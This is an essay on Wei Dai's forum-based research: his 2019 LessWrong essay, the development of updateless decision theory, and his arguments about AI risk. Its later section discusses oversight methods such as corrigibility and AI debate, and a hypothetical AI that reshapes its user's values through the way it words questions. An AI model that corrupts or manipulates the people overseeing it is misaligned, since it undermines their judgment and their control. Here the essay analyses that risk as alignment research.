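# Wei Dai's "Forum participation as a research strategy" and alignment research by comment

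## What Wei Dai argued in 2019

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and independent researcher, uses the term "forum participation", or FP, for doing research mostly by reading other people's posts on research forums, commenting on them and joining the discussions underneath. Dai recommended it in *Forum participation as a research strategy*, a short essay posted on the website LessWrong on 30 July 2019. The essay draws on Dai's own working life. Many of the people who replied had in mind AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

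Dai first became known in cryptography as the author of Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic algorithms that dates from 1995. In November 1998 Dai proposed b-money, an early design for digital cash. Dai's home page describes it as a scheme for untraceable pseudonyms to pay one another and enforce contracts without outside help. Ten years later Satoshi Nakamoto (2008), the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, wrote to Dai about citing b-money in a forthcoming paper that would turn its ideas into a working system.

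Dai published little in the usual academic form. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, a chronology that starts in 1994, lists two Microsoft patents and a handful of papers, including 2007 work with Ted Krovetz on VMAC, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message. Nearly everything else is a post to a mailing list or a blog. Dai announced Crypto++ releases and b-money on Cypherpunks, a list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. From 1997 Dai also wrote to Extropians, a list about future technology. In January 1998 Dai launched everything-list, where people discussed the idea that all possible universes exist, and by 2002 was writing to SL4, a list about advanced AI. The chronology mainly lists threads that Dai started, so it leaves out most of Dai's replies, which by Dai's own account were the bulk of the work.

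LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in February 2009, and Dai was posting there by April. Readers vote on posts and comments, and each item's score is called its karma. Users earn their own karma from the votes on what they write. The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research where only members can post.

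### The claim

The essay begins with Dai's embarrassment at being asked what an "independent researcher" does. Dai's best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums, and they had brought some recognition. But the work was mostly commenting on other people's posts, joining discussions, and occasionally writing up a new idea that came up along the way, and Dai guessed that this doesn't fit most people's image of research. One commenter blamed the image, writing that many people take research to mean papers in prestigious journals and have no model of where those papers come from.

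Dai got rid of the embarrassment by endorsing the habit, and recommended that other people at least try it.

Dai claimed that commenting on forums makes the commenter a better researcher, and set aside the separate argument that blog posts and forum threads are a good way for a research community to communicate. A forum could help a field a lot while taking up the time of the people who keep it going, much as refereeing does at journals. Commenting would then be a public service but a poor career plan, so the value of LessWrong as an institution doesn't establish Dai's claim. Testing it would require finding out whether people who comment a lot do better work than they would have done otherwise. Dai offered a single case, with no comparison to people who tried the same thing without success.

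### Six benefits

The first benefit Dai lists is that commenting takes little effort. It feels more like play than work to Dai, so akrasia, the failure to do what one thinks one should, is rarely a problem. One exception is that Dai sometimes writes comments when a post would be a better use of the time, because posts are harder to write. Dai considered this benefit the least likely to generalize and acknowledged possibly being "an extreme outlier", but suggested that practice might also make commenting easier for most people.

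One commenter also found commenting easy and full posts hard, and expected most people to feel the same. This is weak evidence, since people who find commenting hard were unlikely to comment to say so. In contrast, *How to Lurk Less (and benefit others while benefiting yourself)*, a February 2020 post that links to Dai's, notes that many people report being intimidated by posting, especially on platforms with their own vocabulary and norms. LessWrong is clearly such a platform.

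Dai next argued that forum participation reveals gaps in knowledge. People who read a post intending to question it soon notice where it assumes something they don't know, and not wanting to ask a "stupid" question in public gives them a strong reason to learn it. One commenter, who had started a machine-learning blog the same day Dai's essay appeared, described something similar. They had found teaching themselves without an audience boring, and the thought that somebody might correct a mistake made them check whether their writing made sense.

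Two other readers, Romeo and John Maxwell, had argued the question at length between themselves and were less sure that the learning happens. Romeo had started out against forum participation and become somewhat more favourable to it, but still thought that online activity needs an "anchor of scholarship", meaning textbooks, research reviews and structured notes, along with longer and deeper conversations. Without these, Romeo thought, it can seem productive in a way that harms both real productivity and mental health. Maxwell agreed that the anchor is valuable. He treated forums as a guilty pleasure, not necessarily the best use of anyone's time but a fairly useful way to goof off for people who will do so anyway. He thought that people who only comment are probably clueless and spread their cluelessness, and that people who only study share little of what they learn.

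This bears on the first two benefits. If commenting feels like play, a person could do it for years and mistake it for work. For Dai's argument to hold, the fear of looking stupid has to make people read the textbook, and for some people it probably does. But it's easier to avoid looking stupid by commenting only on posts that require no background, and Dai gave no reason to think people won't do that instead.

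Commenting also kept Dai up to date. People often lack the motivation to follow others' research even when it would be a good idea, and wanting to join a discussion can motivate them. Dai had not been following Stuart Armstrong's work on counterfactual oracles, a design for question-answering AI, until there was a contest on the subject. Dai read the latest posts in order to take part and found them interesting.

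Dai fairly often thought of an argument against a particular post, realized it applied more generally, and later expanded it into a separate post.

Dai also argued that forum participation produces new ideas through cross-fertilization. A person who comments on many threads has to think hard about many lines of research, which can lead to new ideas in two ways. Partial ideas from different people may combine into a more or less coherent whole, which is how Dai accounted for updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of how an agent should choose. Or someone's latest idea may turn out to fit a different topic. Dai's examples of this were the "human safety problem", the worry that human values can fail in unfamiliar situations as machine-learning systems do, and an analogy between philosophy and the harder classes of problem in computational complexity theory. The essay's argument depends mostly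 on these examples, because plenty of activities help a researcher keep up with the literature, but it would be much more surprising if a pastime that feels like play regularly produced new theories.

Last, Dai thought commenting was good preparation for explaining one's own ideas, because researchers learn what their colleagues know and believe, and practice getting a point across to them.

One commenter said that chatting with colleagues in an office brings most of the same benefits as a forum, with the main exception of practice at writing, and thought this explained why remote researchers gain so much more from forums than other people do. Someone replied that a forum lets a person follow many more lines of research than an office does, and carry ideas between them. The commenter doubted this, because places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity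 Institute and OpenAI had roughly 30 to 150 researchers thinking about a wide range of areas, which seemed broadly comparable to the number of researchers active on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Workshops and job moves spread ideas further. The commenter predicted that many people in such places would find a forum's signal-to-noise ratio too low and would stay away.

The reply was that forums give more useful information for the effort, because a reader can easily skip a dull post, whereas showing a lack of interest in person may hurt someone's feelings, and because people are readier to share half-baked ideas at workshops. The same person still went to workshops occasionally, partly to hear opinions that people don't share online.

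The office objection doesn't refute the benefits Dai describes, but it does mean that fewer people need a forum to get them. An independent researcher without a forum may have very little conversation about their research. We can't infer much from Dai's experience about what a researcher with forty colleagues in the same office would gain from one.

A first-time commenter asked how people who mainly write on forums can tell whether they are making progress, without publication to show that they have contributed to a field. The answer in the thread was to look at karma and replies. Upvotes might reflect groupthink, but academic peer review runs the same risk, and one has to keep that uncertainty in mind.

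LessWrong's annual review has since provided a little evidence on how far to trust karma. Each year, users vote on the best posts from an earlier year. In *2019 Review*, which announced one set of results in February 2021, Oliver Habryka of the site's team reported little correlation between votes and karma for the second year running. This may be partly because posts need nominations to reach the vote, so few low-karma posts get in, and a correlation looks weaker over a narrow range. Still, a researcher who relies on karma is using scores that don't closely match the same community's judgment a year or so later. The later vote can't rule out groupthink either, since the voters come from that community.

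### Four recommendations

Dai advised readers to comment more, since nothing else is necessary to get the benefits. Dai suggested that anyone who couldn't overcome the disincentives to commenting should say so, so that the forum's administrators could try to help. Dai had already written a separate post about these disincentives. Dai added that people who find good comments hard to write might find it easier with practice.

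Dai also wanted people to see that commenting benefits them as well as others. Some see it mainly as a service to other researchers or to the community. *How to Lurk Less* emphasizes this service: comments give writers feedback, so readers who want more of what they like should leave some. In the comments, Dai added that the recommendations weren't for everybody, and that a researcher could comment a little more than before without making it a primary strategy.

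Dai's remaining recommendation was for institutions. Dai knew of no organization that explicitly encouraged researchers to spend most or much of their time commenting on forum posts, and suggested that perhaps some should, by paying people who do it well, giving them status, or both. In a discussion two years earlier, Dai had already called status a significant motivation "even for me" and said that one can in some sense trace even intellectual curiosity back to it.

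### The earlier case against peer review

That discussion took place under a 2017 post, which the 2019 essay links to in its first line. In the post, Dai argued that open online discussion is a better filter than pre-publication peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a paper to a few selected and usually anonymous experts before accepting it. The 2017 argument was about how a community should sort its work, while the 2019 claim was about individuals. But the later claim depends on the earlier one, because commenting is a poor use of a researcher's time if the forum can't separate good work from bad.

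The post grew out of an argument about why academics put up with peer review. Defenders of peer review had said that it saves time, because without it cranks and people with long-refuted ideas would overwhelm researchers. Dai answered that both are easy to spot on a forum. If an article falls within Dai's own specialty, Dai can judge it easily and comments if it is interesting. Otherwise Dai uses its votes and other people's comments to decide whether it deserves more attention. This way, every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in their field, and only one of them needs to notice that a piece may be promising and comment on it for the others to join in. Because everything is public, an ill-considered comment hurts the commenter's reputation.

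Some invented numbers show the effect of the "only one" rule. Suppose each specialist has a one in ten chance of recognizing that an unusual paper is good. Two reviewers who judge independently and must both approve will pass it one time in a hundred. If thirty specialists see it on a forum and any one of them can bring it to the others' attention, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But a bad paper that fools one specialist in ten has the same chance of getting through. A rule that rarely misses good work will also let a good deal of bad work through to the next stage, so the scheme depends on people who are willing to read that work and write down what is wrong with it.

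An academic who replied to the post said that this is where it breaks down, because sorting out cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up on it. The commenter had given up on doing it at LessWrong too, though they agreed that peer review has plenty of problems. Dai conceded that it might be too much for someone whose livelihood depends on academic work and who would have to do the sorting on top of that, but said it didn't seem so bad for someone who only took part in forums. Dai also suggested that a busy academic could read only posts that already had many votes, or favourable comments from people they trust. This is sensible for an individual academic, but they can't all do it, since somebody has to read the posts that nobody has voted on yet.

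Another commenter defended peer review on the grounds that it improves papers. Two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in one of the commenter's articles, after the journal gave them a questionnaire and required a couple of pages from each. The same two people might have ignored the article if it had only been posted online. Dai's scheme has no such requirement. A forum can direct attention to work that looks promising, but nobody there has to go through a dull paper line by line, and a paper that attracts no comments may be sound or just boring. A further commenter thought the outcome depends on who the peers are and which forums one uses, and that both systems have trouble finding honest and competent readers.

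Someone then suggested that, if mailing lists work better than peer review, a funder such as Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, could set one up for academics in AI safety and award grants based on the discussions. Dai opposed this, arguing that online discussions probably work as well as they do partly because no money depends on them, and that they might become unproductively political if grants did. Dai preferred to adopt whatever reforms of academic peer review turned out to work, and to maintain several AI safety institutions with different cultures, without making academic publication a condition of funding.

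This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 proposal to pay people for commenting. A stipend for a year of forum work would partly avoid the conflict, because less money would depend on any one exchange than if a grant committee were reading the thread. But the funder would still have to decide whose participation had been "effective", and commenters would know that the funder was reading. Dai had described the general problem in 2017, when writing about academia, where it is hard to reward publishing only when it leads to something good, so papers and citations are easier to count. The equivalent measure for comments would be karma, and Dai didn't explain in 2019 how a funder could avoid relying on it.

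### Reception

Readers mostly liked the essay. It has 154 points and 45 comments on LessWrong, which lists it second among posts about the site's role in intellectual progress, after Anna Salamon's essay on the value of a single place for conversation. One reader called it a key piece of "how to build a modern institution of intellectual progress".

Dai's essay also went through LessWrong's review of 2019 posts. As *The LessWrong 2019 Review* explains, users first nominated posts, then reviewed any that had at least two nominations, and then voted under a form of quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post uses up more of a voter's points than the last. LessWrong's list of posts from that year shows one review for Dai's essay. Evan Hubinger's post on "deep double descent", a puzzle in machine learning, had almost the same karma but four reviews. Eighty-eight people voted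 on 116 posts. Among the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* ranked first, and Dai's essay was not in the top fifteen.

The LessWrong team printed "Forum participation as a research strategy" in *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of four small books containing what the site describes as its best essays from 2019. Ben Pace, who led the project, announced the set in *Book Launch* (2021) and recommended it to people who don't check the site regularly.

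## Updateless decision theory and the forums behind it

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is the 2019 essay's main example of a theory that grew out of forum discussion. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what will happen. Under most theories, the agent uses its observations to rule out possibilities, then picks the best action given what is left. Under UDT, the agent instead keeps all the possibilities it started with and picks the response that does best across them. Dai published the theory on LessWrong in August 2009, but the idea behind it is at least eight years older.

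### Mailing lists, 1997 to 2007

Dai came to the subject through anthropic reasoning, or reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer. In September 1997, as a newcomer to the Extropians list, Dai described a volunteer who takes a sleeping pill. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, duplicates the sleeper and wakes both people in identical rooms. The question is how likely it is that the person waking up is the clone. The answer is 1/4 if one gives heads a probability of 1/2 and splits it evenly between the two people, or 1/3 if one treats the three people who might wake up as equally likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) replied the next day.

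Dai started everything-list four months later, partly to discuss such questions. In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) suggested discussing what probabilities to assign to being in one universe or another, and whether, before observing anything, one should expect there to be many observers.

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, proposed a way to avoid anthropic arguments. These require a "reference class", the set of observers that one might have been, and nobody agreed on how to choose it. But a machine with no experiences, which most proposals leave out of the class, could still use a theory of the universe to pursue a goal. It could work out what would follow if all instances of it made the same choice, without needing the probability of being any particular instance.

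At least two people replied, one of them to recommend related work by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. But in comments under *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, a LessWrong post of November 2025, Dai recalled that only Hal Finney, a programmer known for work on digital cash, seriously tried to understand the idea, and that Finney couldn't or didn't appreciate it. Finney's objection in *relevance of the real measure*, a December 2001 thread, gives some sense of why. Finney argued that people will probably experience the more likely outcome, so they can't set the weights on outcomes however they like. Someone who cared only about an unlikely outcome could bet on it and be rational in a sense, but would do badly in practice.

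In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked how many people on everything-list shared an interest in decision theory for a world where all universes exist. That June, Finney asked whether it's better to run one very pleasant experience twice, or to run it once along with a slightly less pleasant one. Dai answered on both lists in a new thread, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*. The self-sampling assumption is the rule that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from their reference class.

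In August 2002 Dai posted to everything-list a general framework for decisions across many universes. The framework starts with a candidate strategy and assumes that the agent follows it at every point, in any universe, where the agent might be making this choice. The strategy passes if the agent at each point would do no better by switching while the agents at all the other points kept following it.

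This test can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma once. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation fails the test, because a copy that switched alone would get 6 instead of 5. Mutual defection passes, which gives them 1 each. The simpler rule from 2001, on which all instances move together, would have given them 5 each. Dai said in 2025 that an agent following the early theory cooperated with its twin, and that Dai "added complications to make it defect instead" without questioning the accepted view that defecting is rational. The 2002 test looks like one of those complications. Dai ended the message by asking whether anyone could simplify the framework.

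By September 2007 Dai had a much clearer example, reprinted in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a 2019 collection of Dai's old messages. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all the copies must give the same answer. Dai would guess "no", because that supports the family in nine out of ten equally likely universes. Guessing "yes" may seem better because 91 of the 100 copies across those universes live in the one where the die shows 0, but the number of copies has no effect on the families.

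### How the algorithm works

At LessWrong, Dai found two people working on related problems. Yudkowsky had been mentioning an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT), under which it can be rational to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Vladimir Nesov had been discussing a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. By Dai's 2025 account, Yudkowsky's hint and the fit between Nesov's puzzle and the old idea prompted a search for one simple theory that would solve every problem then known.

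Dai posted the result, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on 13 August 2009. Dai wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so the post was an attempt to "synthesize some of the ideas discussed in this forum", along with a few of Dai's own.

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision procedure, a program called S. Its input X contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and its output Y is the decision. Dai treats the world as a program too, one that runs S on X in one or more places and continues according to the output. Choosing Y therefore determines what happens in all those places at once. It also affects any part of the world logically tied to S, such as an accurate prediction of what S will do.

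The AI doesn't know which program the world is, so its designers give S a list of candidates and a utility function U. A history E records how all of the candidates run, and U(E) is how much the AI values that outcome. For each possible output Y, S estimates P_Y(E), the probability of each history if S were to answer X with Y. It then computes

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all histories E, and returns the Y with the highest total. The probabilities come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, because working out the consequences of an output exactly would take too much computation. Dai simply assumed that such a subroutine exists, and described the handling of uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem.

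S never uses X to rule out candidate worlds. Each world's weight is part of U and stays the same whatever the AI sees.

Counterfactual mugging shows the difference this makes. The AI starts with $100, and Omega, a powerful predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. If the predictions are perfect, an AI that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, or $5,050 on average. An AI that refuses has $100 either way. If the predictions are right with probability p, paying is worth 50 + 5,000p on average and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000p. Paying is therefore better whenever p is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

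An AI that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because it now gives tails a probability of zero and is comparing $0 with $100. Before the toss, though, it would gladly have promised to pay. LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* treats such conflicts between an agent's earlier and later preferences as the main reason for UDT. These conflicts matter for AI because a system that disagrees with its future self has an incentive to rewrite itself.

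One objection is that an AI that has seen heads knows it is giving away $100 for nothing. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, answers that the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, so the AI gains overall by paying. This is convincing if the AI still cares about the world where the coin landed tails, but if it only cares about money in its own world, it needs another reason to pay.

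Dai's second example shows how an agent like this can still learn. An AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white, and it scores best on average when its stated probabilities match the true proportions. In Dai's sample run it gives red a probability of 1/2, then 4/9 after one red ball, then 3/8 after two, just as ordinary updating would. What S outputs after seeing one red ball only affects the runs in which the first ball is red, so S can ignore the others. In counterfactual mugging S can't ignore tails, because Omega's payment on tails depends on its prediction of what the AI would do on heads.

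### Yudkowsky's reply

One commenter on Dai's post asked how anybody was supposed to make sense of all the references to TDT when Yudkowsky hadn't published it. Dai asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't said earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky quoted that question at the top of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he posted on 19 August, six days after Dai's post.

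Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that one could in principle carry out. Yudkowsky's example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Someone who knows exactly how both are built may still not know the answer. If they learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, they will conclude that the one on Venus does too, though no signal has passed between them. In a standard causal diagram, any uncertainty that remains about the two calculators should be independent once their starting states are known. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the result of the calculation, with both displays depending on it.

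A decision is also the result of a calculation. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled that result in every copy or simulation running the same calculation, so it cooperates with its twin. But it still updates on what it sees, so it coordinates only with copies in worlds that its observations allow. After seeing heads, it no longer counts the tails world, so it refuses to pay Omega. Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

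### The repair of February 2010

Six months later Dai found a flaw. In his example, Omega has copied you and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, they get $10 each, and otherwise they get nothing.

The original algorithm, now called UDT1, looks for the best output for the input it receives. A copy that sees "1" can't tell whether A is better than B without knowing what the copy that sees "2" will do. If it assumes that both will give the same answer, A and B are both worth nothing. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series by the LessWrong user Diffractor, quotes a passage in which Dai admitted to having assumed that the best overall strategy would somehow emerge from choosing the best action each time.

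UDT1.1 chooses a whole strategy at once, which here means an option for each number. Of the four possible strategies, the two that assign different options to the two numbers are worth $10 to each copy. The algorithm chooses a strategy before it looks at its input (McAllister 2011, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*). Both copies therefore choose the same one, even though two are equally good, and each then looks up its own number.

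UDT1 can fail even when the options aren't tied. The LessWrong wiki describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and must choose between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If a UDT1 agent expects that it would have taken $10 under the other result, it will take $10 under this one too. UDT1.1 compares strategies that cover both results, so it always takes $20.

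On LessWrong, one commenter argued that the repair wasn't necessary, since a UDT1 agent with the right mathematical intuition would get the $10 in Dai's example. Another called this cheating, because it builds the right strategies into the intuition from the start. The reply was that Dai hadn't explained where the intuition comes from either. This is a fair point about UDT1, but it also shows how much Dai had left for the mathematical intuition subroutine to do.

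### What became of it

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Dai raised two problems that remained after the discussion ended. The first arises when two UDT agents play the prisoner's dilemma and one has far more computing time. While working out what to do, that agent may simulate the other, learn its choice and then defect. In January 2011 Dai sent a private mailing list on decision theory a further version, UDT2, in which the agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. Dai wrote in 2019 of not being very happy with UDT2.

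Dai's other problem involves two TDT agents and one that follows causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent considers only what its action physically causes, so it always defects. The three are paired at random and don't know whom they are facing. With the payoffs used above, a TDT agent expects 2.5 if it cooperates, because half the time it meets the other TDT agent, which also cooperates. If it defects, so will the other TDT agent, and it gets 1. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 every time. It would get only 5 if it switched to TDT, so it has no reason to switch.

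Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dai calls it MIRI's variant of UDT. An FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT recommended each of the available actions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this can require supposing something logically impossible, since FDT in fact recommends only one of them. He adds that the theory needs a way to work out probabilities under such a supposition. According to Soares, Dai didn't endorse FDT's use of causal diagrams for this and still wanted a method based on ordinary conditional probability.

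By September 2023 Dai was unsure whether UDT was "even on the right track". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai listed seven problems, most of them wide open, including the case of the three agents. Another involves selfish preferences. UDT assumes that an agent doesn't care specially about whichever copy of itself it happens to be, but people seem to. A third goes back to the sleeping volunteer of 1997. Under UDT, the different ways of counting observers turn into different preferences about outcomes, and Dai asked whether this is right and where such preferences come from. Dai had by then mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved.

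In the comments, someone answered that the CDT agent wins only because it belongs to a smaller group. Dai replied that a single TDT agent among two CDT agents gains no such advantage. Another commenter thought their own research programme could handle most of the list. When Dai asked them to work through the three-agent case, they found that some of their earlier claims were wrong, though they still thought UDT's basic intuition was sound.

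### How much the forums contributed

In the 2017 discussion of peer review, someone remarked that Dai had come up with UDT alone. Dai replied that UDT would probably not have existed without Extropians, everything-list and LessWrong, which provided both motivation and feedback.

In the November 2025 post, however, Dai describes having been almost completely alone for many years with several ideas, including b-money and the early form of UDT, and gives two likely reasons for their success. One is self-skepticism, which Dai learned in cryptography, where people who overlook a flaw in their own proposal risk public humiliation. The other is independence from employers and research institutions. Dai mentions forums mainly to say that the status games people play there probably cause distortions of their own.

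Much of the conflict goes away if we separate the idea of not updating from the theory that Dai published in 2009. Dai had the idea by 2001, after trying many other approaches to anthropic reasoning and then turning to decision theory as the source of probability theory. There is little sign that forum feedback produced it. Finney didn't accept the idea, though his objections gave Dai something to argue against and at least one of his questions led to a new thread. Apparently no one on the lists talked Dai out of a version of the theory in which an agent defects against its twin. The 2025 account is more convincing for this stage.

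The lists may still have provided motivation, as Dai said in 2017. Dai kept writing to them about these questions for years with very little encouragement. We can't tell whether one attentive reader was enough or Dai would have continued without one.

The case for feedback is much stronger for the 2009 theory. The idea had gone eight years without a simple formulation, but the UDT post came only four months after Dai's first LessWrong post, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 April 2009. We also don't have to rely on Dai's memory, because Dai acknowledged the forum's ideas in the UDT post itself, and Yudkowsky credited Nesov along with Dai within a week. This is close to the 2019 essay's description of partial ideas from different people combining. The February 2010 repair fits the 2025 account better, since Dai found the flaw by testing Dai's own theory.

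It's less clear that the forum was essential even in 2009. Yudkowsky had answered Dai's question about clones twelve years earlier, so sharing a mailing list with him hadn't been enough. By 2009, however, Yudkowsky was hinting at a theory of cooperation, and Nesov had a puzzle that suited Dai's old idea. Three colleagues in an office might have made the same connection. But Dai was unlikely to end up in such an office, having avoided academic research after an early paper got peer reviews that Dai considered nonsensical.

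Dai had also been thinking about anthropic reasoning for more than a decade when he joined LessWrong. Someone who started commenting in 2009 without that background could have read the same hints from Yudkowsky and Nesov and had nothing to combine them with.

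## Arguments about AI risk that began in discussion

From 2018, Dai wrote more and more about what could go wrong with advanced AI. Several of these arguments were responses to proposals others had made shortly before, so it's easier than with UDT to tell what came from the discussion and what Dai added.

### The human safety problem

Many plans for safe AI put people in charge of the AI. Dai argued in two posts that these people may not be safe either. The posts are dated December 13 and 16, 2018, on LessWrong's topic page *Human-AI Safety*.

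In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai applied two known faults of machine-learning systems to humans. A system trained on one kind of data often behaves badly under distributional shift, when it is given a different kind. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are free of similar problems, and worried that even an "aligned" AI could corrupt them unintentionally.

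Dai was partly answering a suggestion about corrigible AI, which helps its users and lets them correct it. The suggestion was that some users care about getting philosophical questions right, and that their AIs could keep them safe until somebody answers those questions. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) wrote that the work on human safety problems was meant in part to show how hard that would be.

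Dai pointed out that it's unclear what a corrigible AI should do if asking its user a question can itself corrupt the user. Suppose a man tells his AI to manage his fortune and to check with him whenever it isn't sure what he wants. It soon has hundreds of questions, such as whether he would rather support his grandchildren or a million simulated people who could live on the same money. Nobody has asked him anything like this before, so his answers depend heavily on how the AI words the questions, and each answer affects what it asks next. After a month he holds views that would have horrified him at the start, even though the AI has followed all his instructions and never tried to persuade him of anything.

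One commenter thought instinct protects people from this sort of thing and that reflection is the real danger. For example, a gut feeling that killing is wrong may stop somebody whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it. In Dai's example, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, and someone has to decide whether it's all right to switch the game off, and whether it matters if they save it first or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Refusing to switch anything off isn't a safe answer, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong too, and suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other.

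Dai also proposed a partial remedy. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to what idealized people would conclude after living in a safe, familiar environment that nobody could manipulate. Simulating them would take far too much computing power at first, so the AI would start by learning from real people. If those people became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could later stop relying on them and work out the goal directly. Dai credited a hint from Vladimir Nesov, whose puzzle had helped prompt UDT, for leading to this idea.

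Dai's longest exchange about these arguments was with Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research. It took place under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a comment that Dai had reposted as its own post to make it easier to find. Shah was planning to tell his readers that he was most optimistic about corrigibility and thought it might "just work". He argued that if the people overseeing an AI care about philosophy, they will worry about their values drifting, and a corrigible AI that knows this will take care. He thought deliberate manipulation was more of a policy problem.

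Dai answered that competition between AI companies would push them to make AIs that obey their customers, including the reckless ones. If AIs obeyed the companies instead, the people running those companies would hold enormous power, which might corrupt them too. Shah replied that questions that corrupt would presumably also corrupt a person who thought of them without any AI, and that the AI could help its user develop a theory of value corruption and hold back the dangerous questions until the theory was ready.

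Shah's reply is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will be useful for philosophy early enough, which Dai doubted. Developers earn more from technical ability, so they may neglect philosophical ability, and Dai thought the obvious way of training for it was risky. Shah guessed that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical ability, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room to improve on them, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. He accepted that Dai's points counted against saying that corrigibility would "just work". Dai did not object to people working on corrigibility, only to statements that might discourage them from looking at anything else.

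Two other commenters questioned how much philosophy a good future needs. Shmi suspected that alignment could make adequate progress without settling its deepest questions. His example was quantum electrodynamics, which became the most precise theory in physics although its mathematics is still inconsistent. William_S distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one, and thought Dai had shown that we risk losing a lot of value, but not that we are doomed. Dai agreed that we might get lucky but didn't want to rely on it.

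Nobody in these threads had any measurements. Researchers could test how easily an AI's questions change people's values, and Dai has since asked for evidence of how serious the problem is.

### Philosophy as a high complexity class

Dai's doubts about using AI for philosophy come partly from an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The analogy draws on a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, to train AI by debate. Two AIs give competing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's case. A human judge rewards the winner.

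Debate is attractive because, in theory, it lets a judge of limited ability settle very hard questions. If the judge is modeled as a computer with time for only a modest amount of checking, then with one AI presenting evidence it can handle the class NP, problems where a correct "yes" comes with a short proof. For example, an exam timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but it's easy to check. If a second AI can reply, the judge can also handle questions of the form "is there an x that works for every y?", and each further round adds another level of what is called the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can handle PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

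To find out whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, a judge working alone might have to examine more lines of play than there are atoms in the universe. But if two perfect players play the game, the judge only has to see who wins. This works only if the players are perfect and the judge never misreads the board.

In December 2018, Dai worried that several approaches to alignment would speed up the kinds of intellectual progress that resemble problems low in the hierarchy. This would be bad if philosophical progress is high in the hierarchy or outside it, because technology would then advance faster than people's understanding of how to use it.

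Dai posted a fuller version, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, in February 2019. It describes philosophy as a slow but general way of tackling questions for which we have no other method. Dai contrasts it with mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate, as in the complexity class NP, with perhaps a couple more rounds to find and fix mistakes. In philosophy, people keep producing arguments, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every problem.

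This alone wouldn't defeat debate, since in PSPACE the number of rounds already grows with the size of the question. It would be a problem if nobody could say in advance how many rounds a question needs. Another of Dai's comparisons is closer to that case. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that can edit its earlier output. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final output is correct, even if it never halts. An observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. If philosophy works like that, a judge who ends the debate after any given round may miss a later argument that would have changed the answer.

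Dai then asked whether machine learning could copy the process anyway. Philosophers propose and evaluate arguments, and the arguments they have already heard gradually change how they do both. A system might learn to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones that score best. But there are few examples to show it how people come up with new arguments, and nobody can directly observe how a philosopher's thinking changes. Dai didn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out either part would be safe.

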